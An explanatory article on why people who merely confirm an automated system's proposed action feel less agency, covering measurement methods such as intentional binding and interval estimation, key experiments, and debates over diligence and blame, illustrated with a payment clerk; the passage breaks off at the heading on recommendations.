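# Reduced sense of agency when people confirm automated actions

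## What it means to confirm an automated action, and how felt agency is measured

Many automated systems work out an action and then wait for a person to approve it. In experiments, people who only press "confirm" often feel less like the author of the result than people who chose the action and carried it out themselves. Psychologists study this effect as part of research on the sense of agency, the experience of causing an outcome through one's own action. The effect matters to companies and public bodies that rely on human approval as a safeguard. It has led to disputes over whether approvers who feel less like authors also check less, and whether the weaker feeling lessens the blame they deserve when an action they approved does harm.

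An accounts clerk releasing a supplier payment is a simple case. Software reads the invoice, matches it to a purchase order and fills in the amount, £18,400, along with the account number and date. The clerk looks over the payment on screen and presses a button marked "Release". Half a second later a green message reads "Payment released", and the money leaves the company's account.

The clerk is an approver, a person who must confirm a machine's proposed action before it takes effect. Confirming means authorising an action that a machine has already selected and prepared. Engineers use the term "level of automation" for how many of the steps of detecting, deciding, preparing and executing a machine performs. Here the software finds the invoice, decides that it is due, enters the amount and makes the payment as soon as the clerk confirms. Without that confirmation, the money would stay in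 the account.

### Four arrangements

People use "human approval" loosely for at least four arrangements, which differ in who selects the action and what happens if the person does nothing.

| Arrangement | Who selects the payment | What the clerk does | If the clerk does nothing |
|---|---|---|---|
| Executing the machine's choice, with no option to refuse | The software | Presses "Release", the only button on the screen | The payment waits |
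| Choosing after a recommendation | The clerk, with the software's proposal in view | Releases, changes or rejects the payment | The payment waits |
| Giving a command | The clerk | Types an instruction to pay the supplier, which the software carries out | No payment comes about |
| Watching, with a power to stop | The software | Follows a list of outgoing payments and may press "Hold" | The payment goes out |

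The clerk is an approver both when carrying out the software's choice and when choosing after the software makes a recommendation. A clerk who types an instruction intends to pay before the software does anything, so there is nothing to confirm. A clerk who watches outgoing payments can allow one to go through without doing anything.

Whether a person who confirms an action is choosing it or only executing it can depend on working conditions as much as on the buttons available. A "Reject" button is of little use to a clerk who has 300 payments to clear before noon and must explain every rejection to a manager. Liu and Li (2026), in *AI involvement scenarios and perceived responsibility attribution*, used two scenarios with a similar contrast in an experiment about legal decisions. In one, an AI system makes a recommendation, which a human reviewer can revise or reject after inspecting the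 evidence. In the other, the system does most of the analysis, and the reviewer mainly looks for obvious procedural errors before confirming. The scenarios differ in what the system does, what authority the reviewer has and how much room there is to intervene, so, as Liu and Li acknowledge, the comparison cannot isolate the effect of any one of these.

Experiments on orders and on free choice suggest that such differences affect people's sense of agency. *What is new with Artificial Intelligence?* describes an experiment in which participants had a weaker sense of agency when they followed orders than when they chose for themselves. The people who gave the orders also had a weaker sense of agency than when they acted on their own. In another experiment, participants' sense of agency was strongest when they had the most alternatives and weakest when they had only one. A clerk with a single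 button is much like the participant with one alternative. A clerk who instructs software is closer to the person giving orders, although the orders in that experiment went to other people. Findings about one arrangement may therefore not hold for another.

### Feeling and judgement

Felt agency is narrower than the awareness that one's body is moving. *Sense of Control in Supervision Tasks of Automated Systems* (Berberian, Le Blaye and colleagues, 2012) describes conscious patients whose exposed brains the neurosurgeon Wilder Penfield stimulated electrically. The patients made movements that looked complex and voluntary, but they commonly reported that they had not made them and that Penfield had pulled the movements out of them. They knew their own arm was moving but did not feel that they had moved it.

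Felt agency also differs from being a cause. *Rethinking personhood and agency* notes that a person may feel in control of something they do not control, and may not feel in control when their own part in the outcome is central. This leaves room for dispute about approvers, because a payment may depend on a clerk's press even if the clerk feels like a bystander.

Synofzik, Vosgerau and Voss (2013), in *The experience of agency*, distinguish two levels of felt agency. The feeling of agency is an automatic sense, formed without reflection, of whether one is the agent. The judgement of agency is a belief about who the agent was. People base it largely on the feeling, but also on the context, their background beliefs and social norms.

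The clerk has the feeling of agency, or lacks it, when the green message appears. The clerk makes the judgement later, if a manager asks, "Did you pay this supplier?" The clerk may well answer yes, because the log shows the clerk's name and releasing payments is the clerk's job, even if the press brought little feeling of agency. Another clerk, who believes that the software runs everything, may deny having caused the payment, regardless of how the press felt. An experiment that measures only the feeling or only the judgement can therefore miss a change in the other.

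### Where felt agency comes from

Researchers first developed the comparator model, one of the two leading accounts, to explain how the brain controls movement. When the brain sends a command to the muscles, it also uses a copy of that command to predict what the person is about to see, hear and feel. It then compares the prediction with what the senses pick up. A close match gives a strong sense of agency, and a mismatch weakens it.

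The model explains why people disown their own movements when the feedback doesn't match them. *The experience of agency in human-computer interactions* (Limerick, Coyle and Moore, 2014) describes a study in which participants moved a cursor with a joystick. When the cursor deviated from their movement by more than 50 degrees, they attributed the movement to another agent. Delays between an action and its visible result have a similar effect.

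A clerk who confirms a payment expects the message "Payment released", and it normally appears, so the predicted and actual effects match. If felt agency came only from comparing the two, there would be little reason for it to fall when a person confirms an automated action.

But comparison is probably not the only source of felt agency. Synofzik and colleagues cite an experiment by Daniel Wegner and others in which participants kept their own arms still while another person's hands appeared where theirs would normally be. Participants who heard instructions announcing each movement beforehand felt a high degree of agency over the hands. They had sent no command to their muscles, so the brain had no copy of a command to predict from, and the instructions seem to have taken its place.

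Wegner explained results of this kind by proposing that people infer they caused an event when they thought of it beforehand, the event fits the thought, and they see no other likely cause. Confirming an action differs from acting alone in the last respect, because the clerk can see another obvious cause on the screen, the software that selected and filled in the payment.

The second leading account, cue integration, brings prediction and inference together. Synofzik and colleagues propose that the brain combines several cues to authorship and weights each by its reliability in the situation. Predictions from the motor command usually get the most weight because they are fast and precise. When they are weak or missing, people rely more on what they see and what they know about the circumstances. The recent review *Working Memory as a Candidate Mechanism* similarly treats the comparator model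 and Wegner's inference as complementary.

For the clerk, the finger's movement is strong evidence of having pressed the button but weak evidence about who chose this payment, because the clerk releases every payment in the queue with the same press.

How easily a person selects an action is another cue to agency, and it is available before the person acts. *From action intentions to action effects* (Chambon, Sidarus and Haggard, 2014) describes an experiment by Wenke and colleagues that isolates this cue. Participants pressed a left or right key in response to an arrow. Just before that arrow appeared, another one flashed too briefly for them to perceive consciously, pointing the same way or the opposite way. Each key press produced a patch of colour after a variable delay, and at the end of each block participants rated how much control they had over the different colours.

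Participants felt more control over the colours that followed when the hidden arrow had matched their response. The arrow had only made it easier or harder to choose a key. Their actual control was the same in both cases, and they could not have predicted the colour from the key they chose.

One possible explanation is that participants noticed how fast they were responding and took speed as a sign of control. Chambon and Haggard tested this by changing the timing of the display so that agreeing arrows slowed people down. Participants also made more errors, but they still felt more control after an agreeing arrow. Chambon and colleagues conclude that the ease of selecting an action adds to felt agency in its own right.

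How this applies to confirming is less clear. A ready-made proposal might raise felt agency by making it very easy to know which button to press. But it may also leave the person with nothing to select, and the experiment on the number of alternatives suggests that felt agency is weakest then. The hidden-arrow experiments don't show which way confirming affects felt agency, because their participants always responded to the visible arrow themselves.

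In *Goals rather than predictions determine the sense of agency*, Schreiner, Neszmélyi and colleagues (2025) question whether prediction matters at all and argue that people compare the outcome with their goal. In each of two experiments, sixteen participants swept a pen towards a target without seeing their arm or the cursor. Some received false feedback that showed a near miss as a hit or a hit as a miss. The comparator model implies that a false hit should feel less like one's own doing, because the movement would lead the person to predict a miss. Participants instead gave higher agency ratings when the screen showed a hit, whether or not they had hit the target.

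The evidence for the goal account in this task is statistically very strong, but the test depends on people predicting their own near misses reasonably accurately. It also relies on ratings, which reflect the judgement of agency at least as much as the feeling. If Schreiner and colleagues are right, approvers' sense of agency depends heavily on what they are trying to do. A clerk who sees the message "Payment released" has fully met the goal of clearing the queue, but can't tell from the message whether the right supplier was paid the right amount.

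### Intentional binding and the clock method

The feeling of agency is hard to measure by asking people about it, because any answer is already a judgement, so researchers usually infer it from time perception. Haggard, Clark and Kalogeras (2002) reported in *Voluntary action and conscious awareness* that people perceive a voluntary action and its effect as closer together in time than they were. They called this intentional binding.

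Their nine participants watched a clock hand that went round a dial on a computer screen once every 2,560 milliseconds (ms). In the voluntary condition, participants pressed a key whenever they chose. The hand stopped after a further random period of 1.5 to 2.5 seconds, and participants reported where it had been when they pressed. In separate blocks, they heard a tone and reported where the hand had been when the tone began. The key press and the tone each occurred alone, so these reports gave a baseline for each event. On average, participants placed the key press 6 ms later than it happened and the tone 15 ms later.

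Haggard and colleagues then made each key press trigger a tone 250 ms later. Participants now judged that the press happened 21 ms later than it did, 15 ms later than in the baseline. They judged that the tone happened 31 ms earlier than it did, 46 ms earlier than in the baseline. Together, these shifts shortened the perceived gap between the press and the tone by 61 ms.

Haggard and colleagues also produced movements that participants did not intend. They applied a magnetic pulse to the motor cortex, the part of the brain that sends commands to the muscles, which made the participant's hand twitch. The tone followed 250 ms later. As a further control, they applied the pulse to a different part of the brain, where it made an audible click but caused no movement.

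| Event before the tone | Shift in the perceived time of that event | Shift in the perceived time of the tone | Perceived gap (true gap 250 ms) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Voluntary key press | 15 ms later | 46 ms earlier | 189 ms |
| Involuntary twitch | 27 ms earlier | 31 ms later | 308 ms |
| Click without movement | 7 ms earlier | 8 ms earlier | 249 ms |

The involuntary twitch and the tone seemed further apart in time than they were, while the perceived gap between the click and the tone hardly changed. Neither movement nor timing can explain why the twitch and the key press gave different results, because both involved a moving hand and a tone at the same delay. Haggard and colleagues concluded that the brain has a specific mechanism for linking intentional actions to their effects.

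They also considered whether attention could explain the shifts, since people tend to judge an event as earlier when they attend to it. They estimated this bias at about 12 ms, much less than the 46 ms shift in the tone. A general bias towards earlier or later times could not explain the shifts either, because the action and the tone moved in opposite directions.

Nine participants is a small sample, and the statistical support for the overall pattern was moderate (p = 0.022), but later work has repeated the basic result many times. *Replicating and Applying a Neuro-Cognitive Experimental Technique in HCI Research* (Coyle, 2013) reports an experiment in which 19 participants triggered a beep that sounded 250 ms later. They perceived the gap as about 207 ms when they pressed a button and about 141 ms when they tapped their own arm. How a person gives a command can evidently change binding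 by more (about 66 ms here) than the entire effect of a button press (about 43 ms). An experiment that compares confirming with acting should therefore use the same button for both.

Researchers also need to take care with the delay between action and effect. In a second experiment by Haggard and colleagues, binding was strongest when the effect came soon and at a predictable time. Twelve students pressed a key and judged the time of a tone that followed after 250, 450 or 650 ms. When the delay stayed the same throughout a block, the judged time shifted towards the action by 97, 35 and 11 ms respectively. When the delay varied from trial to trial, the shift was 32 ms at the shortest delay, and at the longer delays the judged time moved slightly away from the action.

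Researchers value binding because participants need not know that the experiment is about agency, and because it comes in degrees, unlike the answer to a question such as "me or not me?" But Limerick and colleagues point out that experimenters typically measure it over less than a second and that it may not suit tasks that last much longer. In the payment case, binding could measure how the clerk experiences the green message, but not how the clerk experiences the supplier's complaint three weeks later. A more basic dispute is whether binding reflects agency or the perception of causes in general.

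### Interval estimation

Watching a clock hand while checking a payment is awkward. Ivanof (2021) also found that the clock's rotation speed and radius both affect binding, which makes it harder to compare figures from different laboratories. Partly because of criticisms of the clock method, several researchers have turned to a more direct procedure, which Moore and Obhi (2012), in *Intentional Binding and the Sense of Agency*, call interval estimation. Participants act, perceive the effect, and state how long they think the gap between the two lasted.

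Suppose, using invented figures, that the green message appears 500 ms after the clerk presses "Release". Clerks who selected and entered the payment themselves judge the gap to be 350 ms on average. The amount of binding is the difference between the real and judged gaps, here 150 ms. Clerks who only confirmed a payment that the software had filled in judge the same gap to be 450 ms, and this longer estimate means less binding, only 50 ms. An experimenter would take this as a sign that the clerks who confirmed had a weaker feeling of agency.

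The difference between the two conditions is more informative than either estimate alone, because some people underestimate short gaps whatever they are doing and others favour round numbers. If a participant underestimates every gap by 100 ms, the error affects both conditions equally and disappears when the experimenter subtracts one estimate from the other. Unlike the clock method, interval estimation gives a single figure, so it cannot show whether the perceived time of the action shifted towards the effect or that of the effect shifted towards the action.

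Moore and Obhi describe an experiment that used interval estimation to study the cues behind felt agency. Participants heard a high or low tone, then either moved voluntarily or had an equivalent movement imposed on them, and then heard a second tone. They judged the gap to be shorter when the two tones matched, and this effect was larger when the movement was imposed. Cue integration predicts this result, since people should rely more on outside information when they have no information from a motor command. Synofzik and colleagues advise caution, because participants may simply have linked two identical sounds.

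### Self-report

Researchers measure the judgement of agency by asking people to rate it. In a flight-simulator study, *Automation Technology and Sense of Control* (Berberian, Sarrazin and colleagues, 2012), participants rated how strongly they felt that they had caused a manoeuvre to avoid another aircraft, from 0 (no causal involvement) to 3 (strong causal involvement). The clerk could be asked, "How strongly did you feel that you caused this payment to go out?", and answer on a scale from 0 (not at all) to 100 (completely).

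Questions that ask participants to rate their sense of agency are quick to ask and address the experience directly, but the answers also depend on what participants know about the task. A participant who has just read that the software selects the payments has good reason to give a low rating, whatever it felt like to press the button, because that rating may accurately describe who did the work.

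Small changes in wording can alter what a question measures. Schreiner and colleagues asked participants how responsible they felt for the target changing colour, but the answer slider ran from "no control" to "full control". Responsibility and control may be the same in a simple pointing task, but they can differ for someone who approves automated actions. A clerk who approves payments may feel fully responsible for a payment, because checking it is part of the job, and still feel little control over what the software proposes.

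### Three senses of responsibility

Suppose a fraudster has changed the account number on the invoice. The software copies the false number into the payment, the clerk releases it, and the company loses £18,400. The question "Was the clerk responsible?" can mean at least three things.

Causal responsibility concerns what caused the loss. The clerk's press is one cause, because the money would not have moved without it. The fraudster's change and the software's copying are also causes.

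Role responsibility is the duty that comes with a position. If the company's procedures require the clerk to check account numbers against the supplier's record, the clerk has that duty for every payment, including those the clerk releases without looking.

Blameworthiness is how much the clerk deserves blame, if at all, which is separate from whether the manager actually blames the clerk. It may depend on whether the clerk could have noticed the false number and had time to look.

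Felt responsibility is how responsible a person says they feel for a decision or its outcome. It is a psychological measure and does not settle any of these questions. Questionnaires sometimes mix different senses of responsibility. Liu and Li measured the human reviewer's responsibility by averaging five items, which they describe as related but not equivalent judgements: legal responsibility, accountability, blame, the duty to prevent error, and responsibility for confirming the recommendation. A lower average could mean that respondents thought the reviewer deserved less blame or had less of a duty to catch the error.

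## The main views on what a weaker sense of agency implies

The argument that connects felt agency with care and blame has three links:

- Confirming an automated action lowers felt agency.
- Lower felt agency weakens diligence, the care an approver takes, which shows in time spent, information checked and wrong proposals caught.
- Lower felt agency reduces the blame an approver deserves when an approved action does harm.

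One can argue that approvers deserve less blame without showing that they are less careful. That argument depends on the claims about feeling and blame, while the argument that approvers are less careful depends on the claims about feeling and diligence.

Each claim can be true or false independently of the others. The payment clerk may feel like a bystander when pressing "Release" but still compare every account number with the supplier's record, out of habit or because an auditor samples the log. In that case, the weaker feeling does not make the clerk less diligent. Alternatively, the clerk may feel no loss of agency, because the goal is to clear the queue and every green message meets it, but still stop checking because the software has been right for months.

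The claim that a weaker sense of agency reduces blame can be false even if the other two claims are true. A company may accept that confirming automated actions weakened the clerk's sense of agency and that the clerk checked less as a result, but still blame the clerk for not checking. Carelessness is normally a reason for blame, so the weaker sense of agency would have to both explain the carelessness and excuse it. The claim about blame could also be true even if a weaker sense of agency doesn't make people less careful, if feeling distant from an act lessened the blame for it regardless of how much care the person took.

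A defendant's sense of agency may also not match the blame they receive in court. The entry on the sense of agency in the Open Encyclopedia of Cognitive Science treats a verdict as a third person's judgement of agency, which can contradict the defendant's own account.

### The loss is real and harmful

Bruno Berberian of the French aerospace laboratory ONERA and several colleagues, including Valérian Chambon and Patrick Haggard, argue that automation weakens the sense of agency and that this matters for safety. They start from what engineers call the out-of-the-loop performance problem: operators who supervise an automated process can lose touch with it and have trouble noticing failures, understanding what the system is doing and deciding what to do next. The usual explanations are falling vigilance, too much trust in the machine and poor awareness of the situation. In their 2012 review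 of supervision tasks, they argue that these explanations have masked the more basic question of how a supervisor in control differs from a complacent one. They propose that the problem may originate in the loss of a sense of agency.

In *What is new with Artificial Intelligence?*, Marine Pagliari, Chambon and Berberian cite evidence that people monitor events they control more closely than other events, and remember them better. Brain activity associated with monitoring the consequences of an action also weakens when the sense of agency is low. Other studies connect the sense of agency with motivation and the willingness to make an effort. The three researchers suggest that losing it could be a form of moral disengagement, which would disturb how people normally regulate their own behaviour. The clerk would then see a false account number as just another item on the screen rather than a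 mistake they were about to make.

If this is right, designers should try to restore operators' sense of agency. Pagliari and her co-authors recommend that automated systems show operators what the system is about to do, and cite a study in which such messages increased people's sense of control and their acceptance of the system. Limerick and colleagues advise designers to balance assistance against the sense of agency, particularly where the human supervisor will be held responsible for failures.

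Pagliari and her co-authors acknowledge in their proposal that some automation increases the sense of agency. In one game, players felt more in control when the computer ignored their incorrect commands, because they performed better. They also accept that a feeling of control can be an illusion, and they think the ethical drawbacks of encouraging such illusions have to be weighed against the benefit of keeping operators engaged. For an approver the benefit is uncertain, since a clerk who feels in control but cannot tell a true account number from a false one is no better at stopping fraud.

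People who hold this view accept the claims about feeling and diligence but are less definite about blame. Pagliari and her co-authors call a reliable sense of agency essential for attributing moral and legal responsibility, but they do not work out what an approver who lacks it deserves.

The claim about diligence began as a proposal. In their flight-simulator study, Berberian and colleagues left future research to test whether systems that strengthen people's sense of agency also improve performance. *Influence of levels of automation on the sense of agency* cites the Three Mile Island nuclear accident and the 2009 crash of Air France Flight 447 as signs that operators may be unable to retake control when automation fails, but it describes lost agency only as a proposed cause of such problems. If an experiment raised approvers' sense of agency without changing the task, and they caught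 no more wrong proposals, that would be strong evidence against this view.

### The main measure does not show a loss of agency

Critics of intentional binding object to the evidence for the claim about feeling. They argue that people perceive an action and its effect as closer together in time because they see one as the cause of the other, whether or not they feel like the author. Berberian and colleagues acknowledge this challenge in their review, citing Buehner and Humphreys (2009) as showing that intentional action is not enough to produce binding and that causality is the critical trigger.

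On this account, a clerk who confirms a payment might judge the gap before the green message to be longer because the software now looks like the main cause of the payment, even if the experience of pressing the button has not changed. *The Sense of Agency in Driving Automation* gives the critics some support by interpreting the flight-simulator result to mean that automation weakened both people's perception of the causal link between an action and its effect and their explicit attribution of agency to themselves.

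Some researchers who use temporal binding are also cautious about interpreting it. *Arousal, interindividual differences and temporal binding a psychophysiological study* warns that weaker binding does not imply that people lost their sense of agency or acted against their will.

The critics can accept that confirming lowers felt agency, but they deny that binding shows this. Without binding, the case rests mainly on ratings, which depend partly on what approvers know about the task. The objection does not directly concern diligence or blame, although it weakens any argument about either that relies on a binding experiment. The critics' view would be harder to defend if binding fell when people confirmed an action even though they saw their press as just as much a cause of the result.

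### The weak feeling is accurate

On one view, people who approve automated actions feel less agency because they contribute less, and the fault lies in the job they were given. A clerk who says that the software really pays the suppliers may therefore be right.

Work by the engineers Nir Douer and Joachim Meyer supports this reading. In *The Responsibility Quantification (ResQu) Model of Human Interaction with Automation* (2018), they proposed a way to calculate a person's causal share, the part of the variation in decisions that comes from the person and not from the machine's output. If software advises a clerk to release some payments and hold others, and the clerk always follows the advice, the clerk's causal share is zero, even though no money moves until the clerk presses the button.

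In *Theoretical, Measured and Subjective Responsibility in Aided Decision Making* (2019), Douer and Meyer discuss a weapon operator who sits in an isolated room and presses a button to authorise a weapon to fire whenever a light comes on. The operator knows nothing about the target except that the light is on, and so adds almost nothing to the decision, even though pressing the button seems to satisfy the rule that a human must stay in control. They write that operators of advanced weapon systems "may feel (correctly) that they have no significant impact".

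Douer and Meyer also explain how an approver can have a duty without much influence. Some operators lack the authority to do what their role requires. Others have it, but the machine has so much better information that their decisions rarely improve on its output. A clerk who can reject the software's output but sees only what it displays has this second problem, and more authority would not solve it.

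They do not themselves conclude that the job is to blame for weak felt agency. They measured participants' considered judgements of their own contribution, not the immediate feeling of agency, and they say they neither recommend nor criticise any way of involving people in a process. They suggest that designers could give operators additional and more meaningful duties, and they warn that organisations may include people only to satisfy regulators. The flight-simulator study also lends some support, because Berberian and colleagues found that participants' explicit judgements matched the agency they actually had.

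People who hold this view accept that confirming an automated action lowers felt agency, but they see nothing wrong with the feeling. They can also accept the claim about diligence. Douer and Meyer expect some operators who feel they make no difference to be less motivated to act when they should, although others may interfere more than necessary. Any reduction in blame would come from the operator's small contribution, not from the feeling. Douer and Meyer warn that holding people responsible for outcomes they hardly influenced can expose them to self-blame and unjustified legal liability.

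This view differs sharply in its practical implications from that of Berberian and his colleagues. If clerks' weaker sense of agency is accurate, a display that strengthens it without giving them more to decide will mislead them.

Cases where felt agency doesn't match actual control are a problem for this view. *Rethinking personhood and agency* reports that people's sense of agency tends to fall when an AI system seems more like an agent to them, even if their control over the outcome is unchanged. In the game that ignored incorrect commands, players felt more agency although the computer was overriding them. A defender of the view would need to show that approvers' sense of agency matches their contribution more closely than it did in these cases.

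### Blame depends on duty and the opportunity to check

Suppose the clerk sincerely says they felt nothing when the £18,400 left the account. The manager can reply that it was the clerk's job to check the account number and that there was time to do it. The philosopher George Sher's theory in *Who Knew?* (reviewed in Notre Dame Philosophical Reviews) supports this reply.

Sher rejects what he calls the Searchlight View, according to which people are responsible only for what they are aware of doing. In one of his cases, a woman named Joliet hears noises downstairs, panics and shoots her son, mistaking him for a burglar. In another, a ferry pilot named Julian lets his mind wander to his girlfriend and runs the ferry onto submerged rocks marked on the chart. Neither is aware of doing anything wrong at the time, but most people would hold both responsible.

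According to Sher, people can be responsible for a voluntary act they did not know was wrong if they had evidence that it was wrong and their failure to recognise this fell below an applicable standard. The failure must also come from their own attitudes, dispositions and traits. The standard covers only what they could recognise and needed to recognise to do their duty.

Sher writes about people who are unaware they are doing wrong, so applying his theory to approvers with a weak sense of agency extends it. But if the clerk can deserve blame without noticing the false number, it is hard to see why a weak sense of agency should excuse the same mistake. Sher's conditions appear to hold if the correct number was one click away and the clerk skipped the check out of impatience. The theory would still excuse some approvers. If the clerk had 300 payments to clear before noon, the failure may have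 come from the schedule rather than from anything about the clerk.

Other philosophers think that Sher holds people responsible too readily. In a review of *Ignorance and Moral Responsibility*, Robichaud (2025) describes Michael Zimmerman's opposing thesis that all blameworthiness originates in wrongdoing that the person knew to be wrong. Zimmerman's thesis would excuse more approvers than Sher's, but it also depends on what the person knew. A clerk who skips a check they know is required has knowingly done wrong, even if confirming the action afterward barely felt like their own act.

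*Unwitting Behavior and Responsibility* (2011) agrees with many of Sher's conclusions but suggests that his theory may justify only a relatively superficial kind of responsibility. A review of *Who Knew?* points out that calling Julian responsible could mean that he should lose his credentials as a pilot, or that his friends should think differently of him. A company could likewise withdraw the clerk's right to release payments without deciding that the clerk deserves moral blame.

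People who think that blame rests on duty and opportunity can accept the claims about feeling and diligence while denying only that the feeling itself reduces blame. They would have to revise their view somewhat if a weak sense of agency turned out to make people unable to notice errors, rather than just less inclined to look for them. *From the Consulting Room to the Court Room?* holds that people who know what they are doing are responsible to the degree that they can exercise choice and control. By that standard, an approver who could not notice an error would be less responsible for missing it, but because of that inability rather than the weak sense of agency itself.

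### A weaker feeling lessens blame without removing it

Blame comes in degrees, so a weak sense of agency might reduce it without fully excusing the person. The closest support comes from research on emotion and obedience, which does not cover people who approve automated actions.

Christensen, Di Costa and colleagues (2019), in *I just lost it! Fear and anger reduce the sense of agency*, start from the importance of control in criminal law. According to *Influence of arousal on intentional binding*, they wanted to simulate court cases in which the defence argues that the defendant lost control. They frightened participants with moderately painful shocks and angered them with an impossible task. Both emotions weakened intentional binding. *The obedient mind and the volitional brain* also calls the reduced sense of agency under coercion highly relevant to legal responsibility, and gives the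 example of a worker whose manager tells them to neglect something.

A defender could extend this to the clerk by arguing that the feeling of having done something often prompts people to ask whether they should have done it. An approver who has little of that feeling must remember to ask without the prompt, perhaps hundreds of times a day. Failing at something difficult usually reflects less badly on a person than failing at something easy, so the clerk deserves less blame for the false number than a colleague who carelessly typed it in. The clerk still deserves some blame for knowingly pressing a button that would send the money.

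Legal scholarship offers only limited support for this argument. According to *Criminal Responsibility and Neuroscience*, criminal responsibility requires that people sense, experience or report some kind of authorship over what they did. A clerk who admits to pressing "Release" would seem to meet that requirement. *Volition and control in law and in brain science* distinguishes the experience of control from control itself. Laboratory studies have found that mild fear weakens the experience, but the paper's authors know of no human study that tested whether a person's own intense fear leads to an actual loss of control.

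*What Is the Sense of Agency and Why Does it Matter?* endorses the argument that felt agency plays a key role in how people attribute responsibility. But even if managers are more lenient with clerks who felt little agency over the automated actions they confirmed, that leniency may be wrong.

This view depends on the claim about feeling and a limited version of the claim about blame. In the form given here, it also assumes that a weak sense of agency makes checking harder. The case for mitigation would be much weaker if approvers with a weak sense of agency found checking just as easy as anyone else. It would also be weaker if carelessness caused the weak sense of agency, because clerks who had stopped paying attention could hardly use the resulting sense of distance as an excuse.

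### The questions that divide them

- Does confirming an action lower felt agency when nothing else about the task changes? Every view except that of the binding critics can take this for granted, but only the proposal to restore the feeling and the case for mitigation depend on it.
- Does intentional binding measure agency, or only the perception of causes? If it measures only perceived causes, the claim about feeling has to rest on what approvers say.
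- Is the weaker feeling a mistake or an accurate report? Berberian and his colleagues treat its loss as a problem in itself, while the reading based on Douer and Meyer treats it as a sign that the approver has little to contribute.
- Does weak felt agency make approvers less careful, or do monotony, time pressure and reliable software produce both the weak feeling and the lack of care? Restoring the feeling would improve diligence only if the feeling affects how carefully people check.
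- Does the feeling bear on blame directly, or only if it affects what the approver could notice and do? Sher's theory leaves no obvious place for a direct effect, and the case for mitigation depends on the feeling making the duty harder to carry out.
- Should designers try to change how confirming feels, or what the approver decides? A clear message before each payment might do the first, while giving the clerk independent information about the supplier would do the second.

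## Whether confirming lowers felt agency

The main evidence that confirming lowers felt agency comes from the flight-simulator experiment by Berberian and colleagues. Participants pressed the same button whether they or the machine had chosen the manoeuvre, so the experiment can separate the effect of deciding from the effect of pressing. In most later experiments, people instead received advice before choosing or gave a command that a computer carried out. The results of these later experiments differ, partly because they gave people different roles.

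### Confirming without an option to refuse

The thirteen participants came from ONERA and had no particular expertise in flying. On each trial, they watched an aircraft follow a set route until another aircraft, marked with a red circle, appeared in its path. To avoid it, the participant or the automation had to choose a new heading, set it with a scroll wheel and engage it. A green light and a short sound marked the engagement. Then, after 750, 1,500 or 2,250 ms, a message showed whether the manoeuvre had resolved the conflict. Participants estimated this delay on a scale from 0 to 3 seconds.

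| Level of automation | Detects the conflict | Chooses the heading | Sets the heading | Engages it |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Full operator control | Machine | Person | Person | Person |
| Machine decides | Machine | Machine | Person | Person |
| Confirm only | Machine | Machine | Machine | Person |
| Fully automatic | Machine | Machine | Machine | Machine |

At the confirm-only level, the participant is in much the same position as a clerk whose screen shows only a "Release" button. The aircraft does not turn until the participant presses a button to confirm.

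The more steps the machine performed, the longer participants judged the delay to be, which means weaker binding. The difference was statistically significant for each increase in automation. The effect was very large, with a partial eta squared of 0.69. This measure runs from 0 to 1 and gives the share of variation associated with the level of automation, after excluding other known sources of variation. Participants' ratings of how strongly they had caused the manoeuvre also fell with each increase in automation, with an effect size of 0.79.

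Participants gave longer estimates when the machine chose the heading, even though they still turned the wheel and pressed the button. Their estimates were longer still when the machine both chose and set the heading. Felt agency in this task therefore seems to have depended on preparing the action as well as choosing it. If the same is true of payments, a clerk who types in an amount dictated by software would feel more like the author of the payment than one who only presses "Release", although neither made the decision.

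Berberian and colleagues conclude that selecting and planning an action contribute to the sense of agency. The comparator model alone does not easily explain the pattern, because the button and the kind of message were the same at three of the four levels.

For each participant, they also correlated the interval estimates with the ratings across the four levels of automation. The correlation averaged −0.84, where −1 would be a perfect inverse relationship, and they regard this as support for binding as a measure of agency. But each correlation rests on only four pairs of numbers, and both measures changed steadily with the level of automation, so the two would correlate strongly even if nothing else connected them. The result does not show that, among people doing the same task, those with weaker binding felt less agency.

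The experiment was also small. At each level, each participant gave nine interval estimates, three per delay, and only one rating. Berberian and colleagues do not report how often the manoeuvres succeeded at each level. If participants' own headings failed more often than the machine's, the messages they were timing would also have differed between levels.

The level of automation made no significant difference at the shortest delay, 750 ms. This is surprising because Haggard and colleagues had found the strongest binding at 250 ms. Berberian and colleagues suggest that binding occurs within a window of time that depends on the task. They compare it to how rats learn to avoid food that made them ill, which works best when the delay fits the rats' normal digestion. They proposed this after seeing the result, and three delays are too few to test it. In the payment example, the green message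 appears after half a second, sooner than any message in this experiment, so the result may not apply to the clerk's screen.

At the fully automatic level, participants pressed nothing, so they judged the delay from the green light and sound instead of from their own press. This different starting event could partly explain the longer estimates at that level. It does not affect the comparison between confirming and full control, because both began with a press.

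Most importantly for approvers, Berberian and colleagues describe no way for participants to reject the machine's heading. The experiment therefore shows what happens when people execute a machine's choice, but not whether a "Reject" button would have preserved some of their sense of agency.

### Acting on a prompt, or only watching

People may also lose binding when a computer merely prompts them to act. In *Sense of Agency in Human-Machine Interaction*, Zanatto, Chattington and Noyes (2021) ran an online experiment in which 180 people each experienced one of three levels of automation. Some participants pressed a key whenever they liked, and a tone followed. Others pressed it when the computer alerted them, and for the rest, the computer triggered the tone by itself. The tone came 1,250 to 2,250 ms later, and participants reproduced the gap by pressing the space bar at its start and end.

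On average, participants who acted on their own underestimated the gap by 29 ms, those who acted on a prompt overestimated it by 31 ms, and those who only watched overestimated it by 84 ms. The differences were statistically significant, but individual estimates varied widely, with standard deviations of roughly 370 to 410 ms. The averages are therefore a poor guide to how any one person experienced a particular press.

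The computer had selected nothing for the prompted participants to authorise, so they were not approvers. The experiment suggests that a person who performs an action can still lose binding when a machine prompts it. The experiment had no self-report measure, so it cannot show whether participants would have described themselves as less in control.

Zanatto and colleagues also had participants memorise either two or eight letters before each trial. This memory load made a difference only when participants acted on a prompt, in which case their average error was 2 ms with two letters and 61 ms with eight. The researchers suggest that the memory task competed with the key press for the same mental resources. A clerk who confirms payments while answering emails could be in a similar position, although the experiment did not involve checking anything.

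*Human-machine sense of agency* (Zanatto, Chattington and Noyes, 2021), by the same three researchers, used shorter delays of 500 to 1,500 ms. Binding was again strongest when the computer intervened least, and this time it was also stronger when participants had less to remember. Some of these delays were 750 ms or shorter, so the lack of an effect in the flight simulator may not reflect a general limit. But the effect of delay differed between levels of automation in both of Zanatto's experiments, so results at one delay don't reliably predict results at another.

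Participants who only watched, in the flight simulator or in Zanatto's experiments, could not stop the machine, unlike a clerk with a "Hold" button. It is still unclear whether being able to stop the machine sustains the clerk's felt agency when they don't press the button.

### Choosing after a recommendation

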